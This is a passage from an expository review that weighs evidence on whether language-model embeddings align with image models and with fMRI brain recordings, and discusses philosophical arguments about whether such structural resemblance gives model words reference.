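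The method also failed with new pooled fits on two smaller collections with detailed captions, although the map learned on COCO could be adapted to them. For radiology images and for molecules, the results stayed near chance even with pooling. In those cases, wrong maps scored higher on the matching criterion than maps fitted on true pairs, so a longer search would not have helped. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a mirror-image map preserves all distances and is almost impossible to tell from the correct one without known pairs. Søgaard's exception for symmetrical arrangements thus extends to nearly symmetrical ones.

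### Do the spaces converge as models improve?

Søgaard suggested in 2023 that language and image models might converge entirely with enough data. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data approach a shared representation of reality as they grow. Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they checked how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model had captions among the ten nearest neighbours of its own caption in a language model. Stronger language models shared more neighbours with image models.

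Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that this test detects only coarse agreement. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In their tests, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. Two image models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. The overlap between images and text held steady only when the tests compared the nearest 1% of items, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection.

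They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models did not continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had found, and their agreement with the image model seemed to level off. The trend partly continued when the models were measured by two older benchmarks of language prediction and common sense.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace part of this disagreement to the captions. Across 21 language models, a model's general knowledge correlated with its agreement with image models at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. The correlation was 0.66 on careful descriptions of photographs, and still 0.59 when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. So better language models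 do seem to agree more with image models when the text describes what is visible. But this test again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so it doesn't address the objection about fine detail.

The answer also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise simply because models get deeper or wider. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that in such small samples, being "near" still means only being in the same broad category.

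A theoretical result also casts doubt on scale as the cause of convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) concerns models that learn to predict the vector of one view of their data from another view. Under idealised conditions, such models of text and images reach the same arrangement if their training treats the same states of the world as alike. One condition is that different states never produce the same text, but speakers violate it when they leave out the obvious. Next-word prediction has the form of a training method that uses part of the vector for details peculiar to text, and no rotation can align those details with images. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes the proof.

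Researchers also disagree about how much fine detail the two kinds of model share. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that their common structure reflects subtle distinctions in line with human judgements. Koepke and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs and machine-written captions of up to 500 words. RSA scores between image and language models were only 51% to 58% of the score between two image models, and captions longer than 100 to 250 words did not raise them further. Within a category, models of the same kind ordered items in much the same way, but language models and image models ordered them differently. If this holds generally, larger text-only models could keep getting better at separating dogs from teapots without ever arranging the dogs as an image model does.

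## Do larger language models resemble the brain more, and would that give their words meaning?

Søgaard and his colleagues have also compared language models with the brains of people who are reading or listening, for whom the words have meaning. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Converge on Brain-Like Word Representations* (June 2023) that larger models' word vectors match brain recordings more closely. They revised the paper that October, and it appears in the workshop proceedings under a new title, *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2024).

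### Finding the word in a brain scan

The recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Eight people read a chapter of Harry Potter in the scanner, and 19 others listened to stories. The fourteen language models came from the BERT, GPT-2 and OPT families and ranged from 4 million to 30 billion parameters.

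fMRI is slow. Its time resolution is three to six seconds, in which a reader gets through several words. To obtain a signal for a single word, Li and colleagues averaged the scans made around the moment it appeared, giving the most weight to the nearest ones. This is called Gaussian smoothing. They took the model's vectors for the words from the same story sentences.

The researchers compared the two spaces by RSA, Procrustes analysis and ridge regression. Ridge regression predicts each number in the model's vector as a weighted sum of voxel values, with a penalty on large weights. The fitted maps convert a brain signal into a vector in the model's space, and fitting one required only 950 known pairs. The researchers corrected for hubs by subtracting each vector's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in the other space.

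In the best case, the right word was among the ten nearest (P@10) about 25% of the time. For Harry Potter, with 1,291 different words, chance gives 0.77%, and fastText's fixed word vectors reached 6.43%. Larger models matched the recordings better in all three families, and deeper layers matched better than shallow ones. The June preprint counts a word as correctly decoded if it is among the nearest five or ten, on the grounds that such neighbours tend to be synonyms or other forms of the word. That reason is doubtful here, since a single chapter seldom contains ten synonyms or forms of one word.

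The two versions differ most in their conclusions. The researchers Mitchell and Krakauer had asked whether language models create something like the concept-based mental models central to human understanding, and whether larger models create better ones. The preprint answered yes to both questions, while the revision makes neither claim. The revision also uses two datasets instead of three and adds the fastText baseline, but it keeps the finding about size.

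The preprint also concluded "by transitivity" that brains resemble image models, since both resemble language models. But partial similarity is not transitive. If A correlates with B at 0.5, and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

### What could produce the match?

Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023) reviewed more than 30 studies of this kind in *Mapping Brains with Language Models* and called the accumulated evidence ambiguous. Much of their concern is with pairwise matching accuracy, a lenient score. The experimenter takes two words and two brain signals and checks whether the map pairs them correctly. Guessing would score 50%, and most studies report 70% to 80%.

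They show that such a score can be well above chance even when the brain signals carry no information about what words mean. Suppose the signals reveal only whether a word is long or short, and half the words are long. The map is then always right when the two words differ in length and right half the time when they don't, which averages to 75%. One study they review reanalysed an earlier experiment with several measures and got a positive result only with this one.

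P@10 is much harder to satisfy. Knowing only whether a word was long or short would leave about 645 candidates in the Harry Potter chapter, and ten guesses among them would succeed 1.6% of the time. The map would have to narrow the candidates to about 40 words for ten guesses to succeed 25% of the time. Word length cannot narrow them that far, but knowing which part of the chapter the signal came from might.

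The method could supply that information, because smoothing mixes the signals of neighbouring words, so words close together in the story get similar brain vectors. Even if the recordings were pure noise, with a fresh random value at every instant, after smoothing with a Gaussian of width σ the signals for two words read Δ seconds apart would correlate at exp(−Δ²/4σ²). With a width of two seconds, words one second apart would correlate at 0.94.

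The language model's vectors have a similar property because they vary with the sentence a word appears in, so the vectors for "broom" and "Quidditch" in the same sentence are both partly shaped by that sentence. If the test words are scattered among the words used to fit the map, the map could place a test word near its neighbours in the story, and the right answer would often be among the ten nearest. Averaging over a word's occurrences does little to reduce this effect when the word occurs only once or twice.

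This explanation is an inference from the method, not a published finding. Li and colleagues mention potential confounds, but not this one. If the explanation is right, and if deeper layers mix in more of the context, deeper layers should also match better. One could test it by holding out whole pages of the story, or by taking the model's vectors from other texts, as the image experiment did with Wikipedia.

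Timing has certainly misled researchers elsewhere. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three datasets from an influential earlier study, concentrating on one in which people read short passages. The June preprint had used this dataset too. When sentences were shuffled before being divided into training and test sets, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the brain recordings better than language models did, and accounted for most of what the models had predicted. Without shuffling, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors together explained most of what the models still predicted.

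That last result weakens Søgaard's claim less than it may seem, because the claim is about words, and fixed word vectors also come from text alone. The fastText score is similar evidence, since its vectors carry no information about the story's sentences and still do eight times better than chance. The gap between 6% and 25% is harder to interpret. Newer models may have better word vectors, capture what a word means in its sentence, or benefit from the shared context.

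Other studies disagree about context. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (Merlin and Toneva, 2022) traces gains in brain similarity among versions of GPT-2 to the combined meaning of several words. The survey also describes a 2019 experiment in which models matched brain recordings well when they represented nearby context, and less well as they took in more distant text. Either a real sensitivity to phrases or signals that blend neighbouring words would produce this pattern.

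Several groups have found that larger language models resemble the brain more, and Karamolegkou and colleagues see this trend as grounds for "cautious optimism". The trend makes a purely accidental match less likely. Shared context could still explain the match, since larger models may also be better at recording what surrounds a word.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) asked whether any network of the right design would match the brain. He compared 19 text-only models with brain recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. As a control, he used three models trained on proteins, with a design similar to BERT's and the same training task. The language models matched the recordings, but the protein models did not. The language models still matched when he reduced each recording from about 200,000 numbers to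 50, so the match does not depend on having a vast number of voxels to choose from.

The best score was 0.65, for OPT-2.7B. Each score is a correlation divided by 0.32, the estimated highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, so the raw correlation was about 0.21. BERT-large and the much smaller DistilBERT tied at 0.46, so scores did not simply rise with model size. Parra cites earlier work in which the match grew with model size but levelled off once models reached roughly human competence in language.

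The protein control shows that training on language matters, but not what the models learned from it, because a protein model has learned no word meanings, topics or grammar. Parra's sentences came from the passages that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed. Unless he kept each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, closeness in time could have raised his scores too.

When Parra removed the models' information about word order, scores fell by up to 0.4, which he takes as a sign that sentence structure contributes to the match. But a model trained with word order may work badly in general without it, so the drop does not isolate the effect of sentence structure. One study in the survey even found that training BERT further on scrambled sentences improved its match with the brain, while training it on ordinary language tasks made the match worse.

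*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 16 people thinking about 180 concepts. The participants saw each concept word in six sentences or with six pictures. Averaging over the six sentences weakens the influence of any one of them, although the models were still given the same sentences as the participants. With sentences, the RSA correlations were only about 0.1 or lower.

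Models trained on images as well as text did better than their text-only counterparts, even when the researchers gave them only sentences. For some of these models, the advantage seems to come from concepts learned in training. This suggests that text leaves out something that the brain's arrangement contains. However, in an earlier experiment with isolated nouns, text-only models did better, even for concrete nouns. Bavaresco and colleagues think people may not call up much visual knowledge when they see a word on its own.

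Their results are also evidence against the idea that more capable models are generally more brain-like. VisualBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, matched the brain better than newer, more capable models that generate text from images. The older and newer models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't refute the trend within a single model family.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It finds a match between language models and brain regions that represent a concept whether people encounter it in words or in pictures. If that holds up, the similarity extends beyond how the brain handles language.

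### Newman's objection

Even a match free of confounds might not show that a model's words refer to anything. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection of objects can be given the structure of any other, as long as it has enough objects and we can choose the relations freely. For example, if we assign a colour word to each of 18 teaspoons and call two spoons "close" when the colours named by their words look alike, the spoons have the same structure as the colours, but no spoon refers to a colour.

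Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this objection to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They accept that the experiments on colour words, cities and image models found real correspondences. But they argue that if a structure-preserving map were enough for reference, representation would be everywhere and the notion would become trivial.

Li and colleagues reply that they specify one relation, nearness, in advance and compare it on both sides, rather than choosing relations freely. This is a good answer to Newman. The spoons match the colours only because someone used the colours to define closeness among spoons, and their actual distances in the drawer would almost certainly not match. Shuffling the word vectors in the image experiment destroyed the match, so specifying a relation does not guarantee one. The reply works best for Procrustes analysis, which preserves all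 distances. Ridge regression leaves more room to create a match because it can stretch some directions and ignore others.

### Is resemblance enough for reference?

Eichholtz raises a different problem, that resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Eichholtz can accept the reply to Newman, which shows that the resemblance is real. Two language models trained on the same text resemble each other closely, but neither is about the other. Resemblance is also mutual, so if it were enough to make a model's vector for "broom" stand for a brain state, it would also make the brain state stand for the vector.

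Another gap in the brain comparison is that it links a language model's representations to brain states rather than to objects such as brooms. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that linking one representation to another doesn't explain how either came to be about the world. The same applies to image models. Linking "lemon" to an image vector helps only if something already makes that vector stand for lemons and not just for a pattern of pixels.

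The second part of Li and colleagues' reply is more promising. They say that structural similarity can ground content if the relations serve a purpose for the system. They thereby concede that resemblance alone is insufficient and add a condition that many philosophers accept. Iwan Williams sets out a common version of this condition in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* The system must perform a task using a component that resembles the things the task concerns, and the system's success must depend on how good the resemblance is.

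His example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for adjacent locations tend to excite each other, so their connections mirror the layout of the surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, a worse match between cells and places would mean worse routes.

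A language model plausibly uses nearness too. At its last step, the model scores each possible next word by how well that word's vector lines up with its vector for the text so far. This partly meets a stricter condition that Mallory sets in *Representation in LLMs*, that computations must act on the relations themselves. But the model's immediate task is to predict text. Its vectors might resemble the brain only because both reflect how people use words, and the match with word use could be enough to explain the model's success. Williams thinks it is an open empirical question whether a text-only model also exploits structure in the world.

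The brain study measures resemblance but does not test whether the model's success depends on it. A better test would alter the arrangement inside a model. If distorting its layout of cities made its travel directions worse, and correcting errors in the layout made them better, that would show that the directions depend on how closely the layout resembles the map.

Eichholtz's other claim, that resemblance is unnecessary, is less of a problem for Søgaard's argument. The argument only requires that structural resemblance be one way for words to gain reference, and other words or systems may gain it differently.

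### Grounding through people and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also believe text-only models can have grounded vectors, but for other reasons. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through some causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state with a function can fail to perform it.

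An indirect connection is enough to meet the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. On this view, a language model that learns from people's writing is connected to things in the same indirect way.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word seems to be a task about text. Their main answer is fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common form, people rank the model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Internal states that help produce true answers then persist partly because they carry information about the world. But people reward answers they believe, so training may select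 for agreement with the raters. The argument therefore depends on the raters being right often enough for truth to explain why a state persisted.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A model trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces' positions, because tracking them improves its predictions. In their 2023 preprint, they also allow that structure might be enough for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning lies entirely in their relations to other expressions. They leave open whether this counts as reference, since such words don't pick out anything in the world.

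This account does not require a model to resemble the brain. Coelho Mollo and Millière even consider the possibility that a model's states are about features of the world that match no human concept. The models in the brain study, BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, were not fine-tuned on human judgements of truth, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument does not cover them, however well they match the brain. It could cover a chatbot that was fine-tuned on such judgements, even if its vectors matched no brain.
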